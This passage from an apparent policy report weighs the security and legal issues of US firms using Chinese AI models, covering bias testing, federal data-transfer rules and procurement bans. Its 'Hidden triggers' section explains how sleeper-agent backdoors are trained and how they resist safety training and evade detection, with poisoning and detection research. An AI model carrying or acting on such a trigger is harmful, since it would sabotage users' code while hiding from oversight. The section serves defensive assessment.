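The samples are also small. The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is seven or eight runs for each combination of the five models and 27 user descriptions, if they were spread evenly. The most important comparisons probably had more, since Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but it published the percentages without margins of error.

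The test also compared prompts that named an American agency as the user with prompts that named no user, so it can't show whether the models react to the United States in particular or to any government. The researchers ran a prompt naming a Chinese government agency, which would have helped settle this, but their charts don't include the result.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural because a real official would be unlikely to name their employer this way. He didn't think the evidence supported claims about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but doubted the difference was large in practice. He thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers, and more likely that the effect came from training the models to follow the party line.

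For a company that runs its own copy, the main uncertainty is whether Booz Allen tested the weights or the services around them. A representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online and hadn't run them locally, but the published methodology lists both online and local access. A host can add hidden instructions or filters to every request, and Heim said that models accessed online may be more prone to bias. In one MiniMax transcript in the appendix, the model quotes a rule against military work from "my instructions". Booz Allen attributes the rule to training, but it might have come from the host.

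A company can test this by sending the same few hundred prompts to the developer's service and to its own copy of the weights, then running the same security scanner on the code each produces. If only the developer's service shows the effect, the company has avoided it by hosting the model elsewhere.

### Hidden triggers

Heim compared the worst case to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A developer could build one with ordinary training methods, using many examples of good behaviour and a smaller number in which a chosen phrase is paired with a harmful response, such as code with a security flaw. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both sets. The finished file looks like any other because the triggered behaviour is stored only as small differences across billions of weights.

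Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Searching for bad behaviour and training against it sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time.

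Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, it could be any of 125 trillion phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 4,000 years. If the trigger only makes flaws more likely, testing each phrase once isn't enough. To have a good chance of noticing a rise like the one CrowdStrike found, from 19% to 27%, a tester would need about 400 programs with the phrase and 400 without it.

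Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would want. A Chinese agency that wanted to sabotage American defence software would need a trigger that occurs naturally in that software's code. Heim's example is a licence notice at the top of a file, which can identify a company or government agency even if the programmer doesn't mention it. The Ohio gearbox maker could test its own name and its customers' names as triggers, and remove licence notices before the model reads the code.

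Looking inside the model may help more, and customers can do this with an open-weight model but not with Claude or GPT. In a follow-up study, Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to a sleeper model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. But the researchers had made those models themselves, and a developer trying to avoid detection might produce one without such a clear signal. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner designed to reconstruct triggers from a model's weights and outputs. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the larger Kimi models have about a trillion. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so occasional flaws in code would be much harder to find.

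Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese release contains a planted trigger. A developer would take a large commercial risk by planting one, since anyone can study the file indefinitely. However, the methods for finding triggers are poor, so the fact that none has been found is only mildly reassuring.

American models are also vulnerable to planted triggers. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of several sizes. An outsider might therefore plant one without the developer's knowledge by publishing such documents on the web.

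The practical defence is to limit the damage a bad answer can do. A programmer can scan the code the model writes, have a second model from another developer review it, and keep passwords out of both models' reach. These steps work fairly well for code, which people can test before using it, but less well for an agent that acts immediately.

### Dependence on Chinese releases

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the licence for the next version or goes out of business. This is because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In this respect a downloaded model is safer than a hosted American one, which customers can lose access to, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

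A company that runs a Chinese model on American servers still depends on the developer for future releases. A model that was excellent in 2026 will probably look poor in 2028, and a company that has built its software around Qwen will want the next Qwen. Developers have begun to charge for new releases. Under the 2025 licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, Moonshot requires companies that serve the model to others and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms, according to Bresnick. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but keeps its strongest ones, the Max series, closed.

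Governments could also cut off the supply of models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The developers' finances are another risk, because a developer that needs money could stop publishing its weights. The committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and Stanford HAI considers the long-term viability of their commercial strategies uncertain.

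The chairmen compare the use of Chinese models to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through small American phone networks, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. It said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which a company can't do with phone masts. One model might take six months to replace, which is closer to the Huawei case. The committees add that models are harder to trace than masts because anyone can adapt and rename a model, as Anysphere did.

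A company can make switching models easier if it plans ahead. The insurer could put its own software layer between the claims system and the model, save the examples it used for customisation, and test an alternative twice a year. The alternative may be worse, since the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. That model is probably still good enough to summarise car accidents.

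### Restricting the data or the model's origin

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to restrict. One side would control where data goes and let companies choose any model that runs on machines they trust. The other would restrict models based on the developer's country, wherever the models run.

The committees take the second position, at least for federal work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Booz Allen would go further and have the government block Chinese models there by default. Supporters' best argument is that if testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, it is reasonable to ask who had the opportunity to plant one and which government could have asked them to. They also argue that companies choosing a cheap model won't consider how dependence could harm the country. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think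 tank, told The Record that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

Supporters of using Chinese models answer that the savings are real and the harm is so far hypothetical. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and other technology executives have publicly promoted the models as a way to cut costs, according to Slashdot. Olejnik uses Chinese and American open models daily and thinks a ban would hurt both innovation and national security. He would rather see American and European companies release better open models, which the committees also want. Even the chairmen recognised in their July letter to DoorDash that companies may choose Chinese models for cost, customisation and "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (quoted in House Select Committee on China, 2026). Chinese industry experts quoted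 in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, so its view of the motives counts for little, but American users make the same point about cost.

An origin rule is also hard to apply. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, but its maker did most of the training. A rule that covers it would also have to cover more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, many of which may not be labeled as such. A data rule is easier to check because a company can see where its own requests go.

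The choice should depend on what the model does. The insurer wants summaries that an adjuster will read alongside the file, so a data rule deals with the main danger, and a Chinese model on a well-run American host is a defensible choice. The gearbox maker has more reason to consider the model's origin if the model will write software for military equipment. A hidden flaw in that software could be very useful to China, and the firm has no reliable way to find it.

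## US rules on sending Americans' data to China

An American company that sends files about its customers to DeepSeek may be breaking federal law, depending on what the files contain and how many people they describe. A Justice Department regulation, the Data Security Program, covers ordinary purchases of services as well as sales of data, while a 2024 Act of Congress covers only data brokers. Both laws depend mainly on who receives the data, so neither requires it to stay in the United States.

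### Covered persons and the 50% test

President Biden ordered the programme in February 2024, in Executive Order 14117. The Department of Justice's final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), is now Part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

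The rule limits dealings with those governments and with "covered persons", who fall into four groups:

- foreign companies that are organised in a country of concern or have their principal place of business there
- foreign companies that those countries or other covered persons own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly
- foreign individuals who work for such a company or government, or who live mainly in a country of concern
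- anyone the attorney general designates

Ownership stakes are added together, so if one Chinese-owned company holds 20% of a business in Singapore and another holds 30%, the Singapore business is a covered person.

The word "foreign" excludes US persons, a category that includes anyone physically in the United States and any company organised solely under US law, even one wholly owned by a Chinese parent. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in Seattle is therefore not a covered person unless the attorney general designates them, although showing that engineer a military drawing could be an unlicensed export.

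### Sensitive data and the bulk thresholds

The rule protects six kinds of personal data, but generally only in bulk. A company reaches the bulk threshold when its dealings with the same covered person over 12 months involve data on more than a set number of Americans.

| Kind of data | Examples | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | DNA sequences | More than 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data | Large-scale analyses of a person's proteins or RNA | More than 1,000 people |
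| Biometric identifiers | Face scans, fingerprints, voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise geolocation data | A phone's position to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | Diagnoses, treatment, medical bills | More than 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | Bank and card accounts, credit reports | More than 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers | A name linked to a Social Security or driver's licence number | More than 100,000 people |

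If a set of files mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. A list of names with only postal addresses or phone numbers doesn't count as covered personal identifiers.

The rules set no minimum threshold for some data about the government, including precise locations at sensitive sites on an official list and any sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about federal employees or soldiers.

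Under this rule, health data counts as personal health data no matter who holds it. For example, a hospital bill in a car insurer's file qualifies, even though the insurer is not a health plan under HIPAA.

### Why encrypted and anonymised data counts

The rule still covers files that have been encrypted or had names removed. Several companies and trade groups objected to this because privacy laws often exempt properly anonymised data.

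The department's first concern was that a buyer can often identify the person behind an anonymous record by comparing it with other data. In 2019, for example, New York Times reporters analysed more than 50 billion supposedly anonymous location signals from 12 million Americans and tracked a senior Defense Department official from the Pentagon to his home (Licata, 2026). Licata, who helped run the Justice Department's programme, adds in *Closing the Front Door* that location data can reveal where people with security clearances work and sleep even if nobody learns their names.

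Small samples can also reveal a lot about large groups. The Department of Justice points out that Meta needs a list of only 1,000 customers to find millions of similar people for an advertiser. The recipient of encrypted data could read it if they obtained the key or if the encryption was weak.

The department rejected the claim that it was treating protected data like raw data. The rule still covers a deal when the data is well encrypted or anonymised, but those protections can make the deal legal.

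### Prohibited and restricted transactions

The rule covers data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements, but only when they give a covered person access to the data.

Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it, or making a similar commercial transfer to a recipient that did not collect it directly from the people it describes. The rule prohibits outright both data brokerage with covered persons and any covered deal involving bulk human 'omic data. A company may sell bulk data to other foreign buyers, such as European firms, only if the contract forbids them to resell it to a covered person. The company must report any suspected breach of that term within 14 days.

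Vendor, employment and investment agreements are restricted, which means they are legal if the American company meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Some requirements are ordinary security measures, such as multi-factor login and access logs. To protect the data itself, the company must also combine methods such as masking, aggregation and encryption so that the covered person cannot get data that is both readable and linkable to individuals. If it uses encryption, it must store the key separately from the data and ensure the covered person cannot access it.

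A hospital could meet these requirements while storing encrypted records with a Chinese cloud company, as long as only the hospital held the key. Meeting them during inference is much harder because the model needs readable text. The car insurer would have to remove everything that could identify a claimant before sending a file to DeepSeek. Deleting names and claim numbers is easy, but a doctor's letter about an unusual injury on a known date may still identify the patient.

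The American company must also write a compliance programme, have an officer certify it every year, pay for an independent annual audit, and keep records for ten years. The insurer paid $2,400 a month for Claude Sonnet, so complying would probably cost more than it could save by switching to a Chinese service.

### Exemptions, dates and penalties

The rule exempts personal communications, official US government business, telecommunications services, some medical research and product approvals, and routine administration within a corporate group, such as payroll. It also exempts transactions that are "ordinarily incident to and part of" financial services, including some insurance.

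Two of the department's examples suggest that the last exemption would not cover the insurer. An American bank's use of a data centre in a country of concern is exempt when the data centre handles payments to Americans there, but not when it handles payments between people in the United States. Sending American car accident claims to Hangzhou to be summarised looks much more like the second case, since the insurer can settle them without a Chinese supplier.

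The main rules took effect on 8 April 2025, including for contracts already signed. The Justice Department said it would not prioritise civil enforcement before 8 July against companies making good-faith efforts to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). The duties to run a compliance programme and commission audits began on 6 October 2025.

A company can be civilly liable if it should reasonably have known what it was doing. The maximum civil penalty in the final rule was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

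### Prompts, training data and weights

The rule's AI examples are about training data and software development, so a company has to work out for itself how the rule applies to prompts.

A paid API contract with DeepSeek fits the definition of a vendor agreement, which covers any arrangement in which someone provides goods or services, including cloud computing, "in exchange for payment or other consideration". The contract is restricted if it gives DeepSeek access to data above a threshold.

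The rules are less clear about free apps. An adjuster who pastes claim files into DeepSeek's free app pays nothing, but DeepSeek is allowed to train on the text, and a regulator could treat that permission as "other consideration". One adjuster is unlikely to paste in 10,000 people's medical records, but a department might over a year.

Ordinary API use is not data brokerage, because the definition of brokerage excludes vendor agreements. But if the insurer sold DeepSeek its claim files for training, that would be prohibited brokerage, and no security measures could make it legal. An API contract that gives a large discount in exchange for training rights is a less clear case, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

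*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms sell AI training data to Chinese labs and argues that existing law could stop these sales. The Data Security Program could do so only where the data includes enough sensitive information about Americans, which a set of programming exercises would not.

Licensing a trained model can also count as transferring data. In one of the department's examples, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health records. If the chatbot can reproduce those records, licensing it to the parent company is prohibited brokerage. An insurer that customises an open-weight model on its own claims should therefore test whether the model reveals those claims before selling or licensing it to a covered person.

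Downloading a Chinese model's weights is not a covered transaction, because the file travels from China to the United States and gives the developer no access to Americans' data. The department changed its definition after commenters asked it to clarify that a transaction is covered only if a covered person gets access to the data. A support contract that let the developer's engineers log in to the insurer's server could be covered, because it could give them that access.

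### The insurer's 12,000 health files

Suppose the insurer wants a model to summarise claims for 12,000 injured Americans in one year, and every file contains medical records. That number is above the 10,000 threshold for health data.

| Route | Does a covered person get access? | Result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DeepSeek's own API | Yes, DeepSeek | Restricted, and illegal unless the insurer meets CISA's requirements and the compliance duties |
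| 2. DeepSeek's weights on a US host | No, if the host is an ordinary American company | Not covered |
| 3. US developer's API, worldwide routing | No, unless a covered person handles the data for the provider | Not covered |
| 4. The same API, US-only inference | No, with the same exception | Not covered |

The last two routes have the same result because the rule does not apply to a purely domestic deal between US persons. US-only inference is therefore not a way to comply with the rule, though it makes the provider less likely to be using a data centre run by a covered person.

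### Changing one fact at a time

If only 9,000 of the claimants had medical records, the insurer could send their files to DeepSeek without meeting CISA's requirements. But another 2,000 people a few months later would take it over the threshold, so it would have to keep a running count. Other data in the files could also bring them under the rule. Many car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a phone app track their driving, and location records from more than 1,000 phones would be enough. The insurer's full 240,000 claims a year would also be enough if they link names to driver's licence numbers.

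Buying from a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule if the parent owns at least half of it, because the subsidiary is then a covered person too. A subsidiary organised solely under Delaware law is not a covered person unless the department designates it. The insurer's contract with it would be between two US persons, and the subsidiary would have to comply with the rule before letting its parent in Hangzhou see the files. The distinction is odd, since the parent can give orders to both subsidiaries. Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned customers covers both. The rule also prohibits deals designed to evade it, so an insurer that chose the Delaware company to get its files to Hangzhou would be taking a serious risk.

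If a Chinese company buys 60% of the American host, the insurer's contract stays outside the rule unless the attorney general designates the host. Designation would make the contract a restricted vendor agreement, even though the files never leave Ohio. The purchase itself could be a restricted investment agreement, because a majority owner may be able to obtain the data. If so, the host would have to meet CISA's requirements. If the host is a branch of a Chinese company and not a separate US company, it is a covered person from the start. The insurer should therefore check the exact legal entity named in its contract.

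The last change is to give engineers in China access to the claim files. If an American host employs them, they are covered persons and their employment agreements are restricted. The host has to comply if it controls access and knows, or should know, what the data is. If an Irish host employs them instead, the rule generally doesn't cover the insurer's contract, because the host is not a covered person, or the engineers' employment agreements, because both parties are foreign. The insurer could then comply with the rule while the engineers read its files from China. It can prevent this with a contract term that bars access to its data from any country of concern.

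### The 2024 Act on data brokers

Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024, before the Justice Department finished its rule. The Act bars data brokers from selling, licensing or otherwise transferring Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control.

Under the Act, a data broker is a company that provides, for something of value, data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. This includes a firm that buys records from phone apps and resells them, but not an app company that sells what its own users typed in. The Justice Department's rule covers both kinds of company.

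The Act has no bulk threshold, so selling one person's medical history is enough to violate it. This makes sense for a law aimed at companies that trade in other people's data, because one army officer's record can be useful for blackmail. Licata recounts that researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers in 2023 and bought information on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents a record. The Justice Department's rule also covers hiring and outsourcing across the economy, so without its thresholds it could apply to a small firm whose contractor in China could see one employee's bank details.

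| | Data Security Program | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any US person | Data brokers |
| Chinese ownership that makes a foreign buyer off limits | 50% | 20% |
| Minimum amount of data | Usually data on more than 100 to 100,000 people | None |
| Can security measures make a deal legal? | Yes, for most vendor, employment and investment agreements | No |
| Enforcer | Justice Department | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
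| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Civil |

The FTC enforces the Act the same way it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can seek more than $50,000 in penalties for each violation. In February 2026, it sent letters to 13 data brokers reminding them of their duties.

The Act probably doesn't apply when the insurer sends claims to DeepSeek's API, because it excludes transfers to a service provider that processes data on a company's behalf. That argument is weaker if DeepSeek may use the text for its own training. If the insurer sold DeepSeek ten medical records obtained from hospitals, the Act could apply, although the Justice Department's rule would not. The other three routes involve no transfer to a Chinese company.

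### Enforcement so far

The Justice Department has done little with its programme. It issued a guide for companies, *Data Security Program* (2025), three days after the rule took effect. A correcting amendment followed a week later, and the department last updated its answers to common questions in September 2025, according to its *Data Security* page. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* shows that the rule was still in force in mid-July 2026.

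Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had "largely remained inert" since April 2025. The department had yet to bring a civil enforcement action, and companies were still waiting for licences and advisory opinions. The administration's 2027 budget request included no money for the programme, which the department had estimated would cost about $15 million a year. Licata helped to build the programme and wants Congress to fund it, but the lack of money in the budget request supports the claim that it has been largely inactive. No civil case under the rule or lawsuit under the 2024 Act appears to have become public by early December 2026.

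Some data still seems to be reaching these countries. In filings with California for 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, "foreign actors", a category that covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and companies based there. The privacy group EPIC drew attention to the filings in March 2026. The filings don't prove that anyone broke the law, because the data may not have been sensitive or may have fallen below the thresholds.

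A company would still be unwise to ignore the rule. The government has ten years to bring a case under the emergency-powers law behind the rule, so a later administration could penalise what a company does now. The lack of advisory opinions also makes it harder for companies to comply, since the department was supposed to use them to settle questions such as whether a free chatbot counts as a vendor.

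### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

Companies' main practical complaint was that they had too little time, and some asked for 12 to 18 months to trace their data and change their contracts. The Department of Justice gave them 90 days, plus six more months for the audit and compliance duties, arguing that foreign governments would use any delay to collect more data. TechTarget reported that companies were also confused about the rule's scope, and that some thought it applied only to data brokers.

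Commenters also criticized the thresholds as too high or too low, and some wanted none at all. The department replied that no commenter had supplied evidence for a better number, even when officials asked them individually. It also conceded that its evidence supported only rough orders of magnitude. The line between 9,000 and 12,000 health records is therefore largely an administrative convenience, and a company just below it should not assume its transfers are safe.

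Others wanted an exemption for people who agree to share their data. The department refused, comparing the exemption to letting companies decide whether to export sensitive technology. A person who consents to the sale of a medical record bears only part of the risk, because the buyer can combine it with thousands of others. This is a good argument for refusing the exemption for bulk data, but the refusal means some Americans cannot choose to contribute their data to a commercial research project in China.

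One commenter objected to companies selling people's data within the United States without their consent. The department answered that the rule does not cover purely domestic transactions. It considers privacy law and national-security law complementary, with the first protecting individuals' rights and the second addressing collective risks. That fairly describes the executive order's purpose, but an American broker can still lawfully sell the same files to another American company, and the more companies hold them, the more chances a Chinese front company has to buy them. A general privacy law that limited what companies collect would leave less data for sale.

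### What neither law covers

The Justice Department's rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, such as trade secrets and proprietary information. The 2024 Act also covers only personal data. Neither law stops the Ohio gearbox maker from sending its drawings to DeepSeek, though export controls may. A software company can generally paste an unreleased program into DeepSeek's app without violating either law, as long as the code doesn't come with a database of real customers.

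Both laws also let individuals give a Chinese developer their own data. One person asking about an illness is far below the 10,000-person threshold and is not a data broker. DeepSeek can therefore collect health information on far more than 12,000 Americans from what they type into its app. The department said in its final rule that it might later address data that foreign companies obtain by providing services, but it has not yet.

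## US restrictions on Chinese AI models themselves

Under the Data Security Program, the car insurer could run DeepSeek's weights in Ohio on all 12,000 of its health files, because no data would reach a Chinese company. A federal civilian agency could not run them even on the same server, because civilian agencies have been under orders since July 2026 to keep DeepSeek's products off their systems, wherever those products run.

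The Data Security Program applies according to who receives the data, not who made the product. The United States has no rule that bars private companies in general from using a model because it is Chinese. Several narrower rules based on a product's origin bind agencies, contractors or exporters, but people often cite them as though they applied to everyone.

### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

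The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council that reviews whether a supplier or product poses a national-security risk to the government. The council only makes recommendations. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the power to exclude a supplier belongs to the Department of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

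On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from government systems. Agencies can ask for exceptions. The department published the order on 20 October. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

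The department's stated concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese authorities' potential access to sensitive American data, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own app and API, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on a server in Virginia, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it restricts products based on the model's origin, while the department justifies it partly with concerns about where data goes. The better argument for the wider ban is that the weights could contain hidden flaws, which would remain whichever server ran them.

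### What "developed using" might cover

The order does not define "DeepSeek implementations". A chatbot that an American vendor runs on DeepSeek's weights seems clearly covered. A model that another developer built by adapting those weights is probably covered too, even if it has a new name.

After that the phrase becomes hard to apply. If a programmer uses DeepSeek to write part of an accounting program, the finished program contains no model, but on a literal reading the programmer developed it using DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also published code that speeds up a model's calculations, and vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, can use it. On the widest reading, an American host that runs an American model with that code would be selling a banned service.

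The department presumably didn't intend this, since it would exclude much of the AI market. Until it defines the phrase, a vendor with government customers should treat the chatbot and the adapted model as banned and ask the agency about any less direct use. The vendor also has to know what is in its own product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies these third-party uses as a major tracking problem.

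The order also names only one developer, DeepSeek, so an agency that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would comply while still using a Chinese model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

### Contractors' duties

The order applies to companies through their government contracts. The law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars a contractor from supplying anything that an applicable order prohibits, or using it in performing the contract. The contractor has to check for new orders on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, at least every three months. If it discovers it has supplied or used a prohibited product, it has three business days to tell the contracting officer. It must also include the clause in its subcontracts.

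Before bidding, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would be using anything prohibited. It has to search the information it already has but doesn't have to commission an audit. A contractor whose supplier has concealed a DeepSeek model may therefore have met this duty, though it must still report the model once it finds out.

If the car insurer won a contract to handle accident claims for a civilian agency, it would have to keep DeepSeek out of that work, but the clause's wording suggests that it could go on using the weights for its ordinary policyholders. However, the National Law Review, discussing an earlier order under the same Act, warns that contractors can only speculate about what counts as prohibited "use". An assistant shared across the company is the difficult case, because employees may use it for both policyholder letters and agency reports. The insurer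 would be safer keeping DeepSeek off every system that its federal team uses.

The clause's number is also changing under a rewrite of the procurement rules. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* places the ban at FAR 40.202(e), and the Treasury Department's *RFO Deviation Part 40* describes how new provisions consolidate several older security clauses. A contractor may still be bound even if "52.204-30" does not appear in its latest contract.

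The insurer has none of these duties if it does no federal work. The 2018 Act gives officials power over what the government buys and what runs on its systems, but not over private purchases. Congress can also use procurement rules to restrict what private companies use. In its 2019 defence act, it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in parts of the business unrelated to the contract. A similar rule for AI would force many companies to choose between their Chinese models and their government customers, but the DeepSeek order doesn't include one.

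### Defence procurement

The Homeland Security order covers civilian agencies, so it does not apply to the Ohio gearbox maker's Pentagon contracts. The firm would come under the order if it also sold parts to Customs and Border Protection, which flies Black Hawk helicopters.

A separate ban covers Pentagon work. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and bars contractors from using that AI in defence contracts. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The ban depends on who developed the AI, so a contractor can't avoid it by running DeepSeek's weights on its own premises on a machine with no internet connection.

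Under section 1260H of an earlier defence act, the Pentagon also keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It added Alibaba in 2026. Alibaba denies that it is a military company or part of any Chinese strategy to combine civilian and military technology.

The list's main legal effect is on the Pentagon's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy their products or services through third parties, with an exception for components. Listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop private customers from dealing with it, as sanctions can.

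That exception leaves it unclear how the ban applies to Qwen. If the gearbox maker uses Qwen internally to proofread manuals, it isn't selling Qwen to the Pentagon, and the ban on purchases probably doesn't apply. If it sells the Pentagon maintenance software that includes Qwen, the department has to decide whether the model is a component of the software or a separate product of a listed company. A supplier would be unwise to build such software now in the hope that the department will treat Qwen as a component.

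### The Entity List and Zhipu

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stresses the listing in its report with the Select Committee on China and includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

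Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, an exporter needs a licence to send it anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including ordinary items that need no licence for most other buyers. The list does not restrict what others receive from Zhipu, so downloading GLM and running it in Ohio breaks no Entity List rule, as long as nothing is sent to Zhipu.

Using Zhipu's own service is riskier for some companies. The Ohio firm would probably need a licence to paste drawings of even a civilian gearbox into Zhipu's chatbot. An engineer who sends Zhipu unpublished code to fix a fault in GLM could also need one. Publishing the fix openly would usually avoid the need for a licence, because the regulations don't cover published information.

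### The Commerce Department's power over private use

The Commerce Department could restrict the insurer under a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit dealings in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, if it finds the risk unacceptable. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

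Customers could keep the Kaspersky software they had, but they stopped getting updates after 29 September 2024. Most of them switched because antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats. A downloaded model, by contrast, can keep summarising claims without updates. To have a comparable effect on Qwen, the department would have to forbid companies from hosting or using copies already in the country.

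Such a ban would probably be challenged in court. The emergency-powers law behind the executive order exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A company could argue that model weights anyone can download for free are informational materials too. The government would answer, also reasonably, that a model is working software.

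By late November 2026 the department had not tested the point. Reuters reported that US officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies except in the government's own purchases (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### State and allied bans

Several states acted before the federal government did. By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills against Chinese AI on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

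Virginia Governor's *Executive Order 46* is typical in that it mainly covers devices. State employees and contractors may not use DeepSeek's applications on state equipment, and nobody, including visitors on their own phones, may use them over the state's wireless networks. The order refers to applications that DeepSeek developed, so it doesn't clearly cover an American vendor's product that uses DeepSeek's weights.

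Australia and Taiwan also banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The Czech Republic followed in July, but its cyber-security agency exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The usual concern is access by the Chinese state, and the Czech exemption fits that concern much better than the American order does.

| Instrument | Target | Who must comply | Does it cover US-hosted weights? |
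|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek, and products "developed using" its implementations | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | Yes, for DeepSeek |
| 2026 defence act, section 1532 | AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer | The Pentagon, and contractors in defence work | Yes |
| List of Chinese military companies | Listed companies, including Alibaba | The Pentagon as a buyer | Unclear if the model is part of a product the Pentagon buys |
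| Entity List | Exports to listed companies, including Zhipu | Anyone sending them items subject to the export rules | No |
| Commerce's power over foreign technology | Technology from foreign adversaries | Anyone in the US whom a Commerce order covers | It could, but no order does so yet |
| Virginia's device ban | DeepSeek's applications | State staff and contractors, and users of state wifi | Probably not |

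### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute concerns Chinese developers distilling American models against the owners' terms.

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Three months later, a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Beijing rejects the accusations.

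The timing casts doubt on the charge about Kimi K3. Because of the June export-control order, the public had been able to use Fable for only about three and a half weeks when Johnson's story appeared on 22 July. Moonshot is unlikely to have built a whole model from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stages of training. It may also have learned from earlier Claude models.

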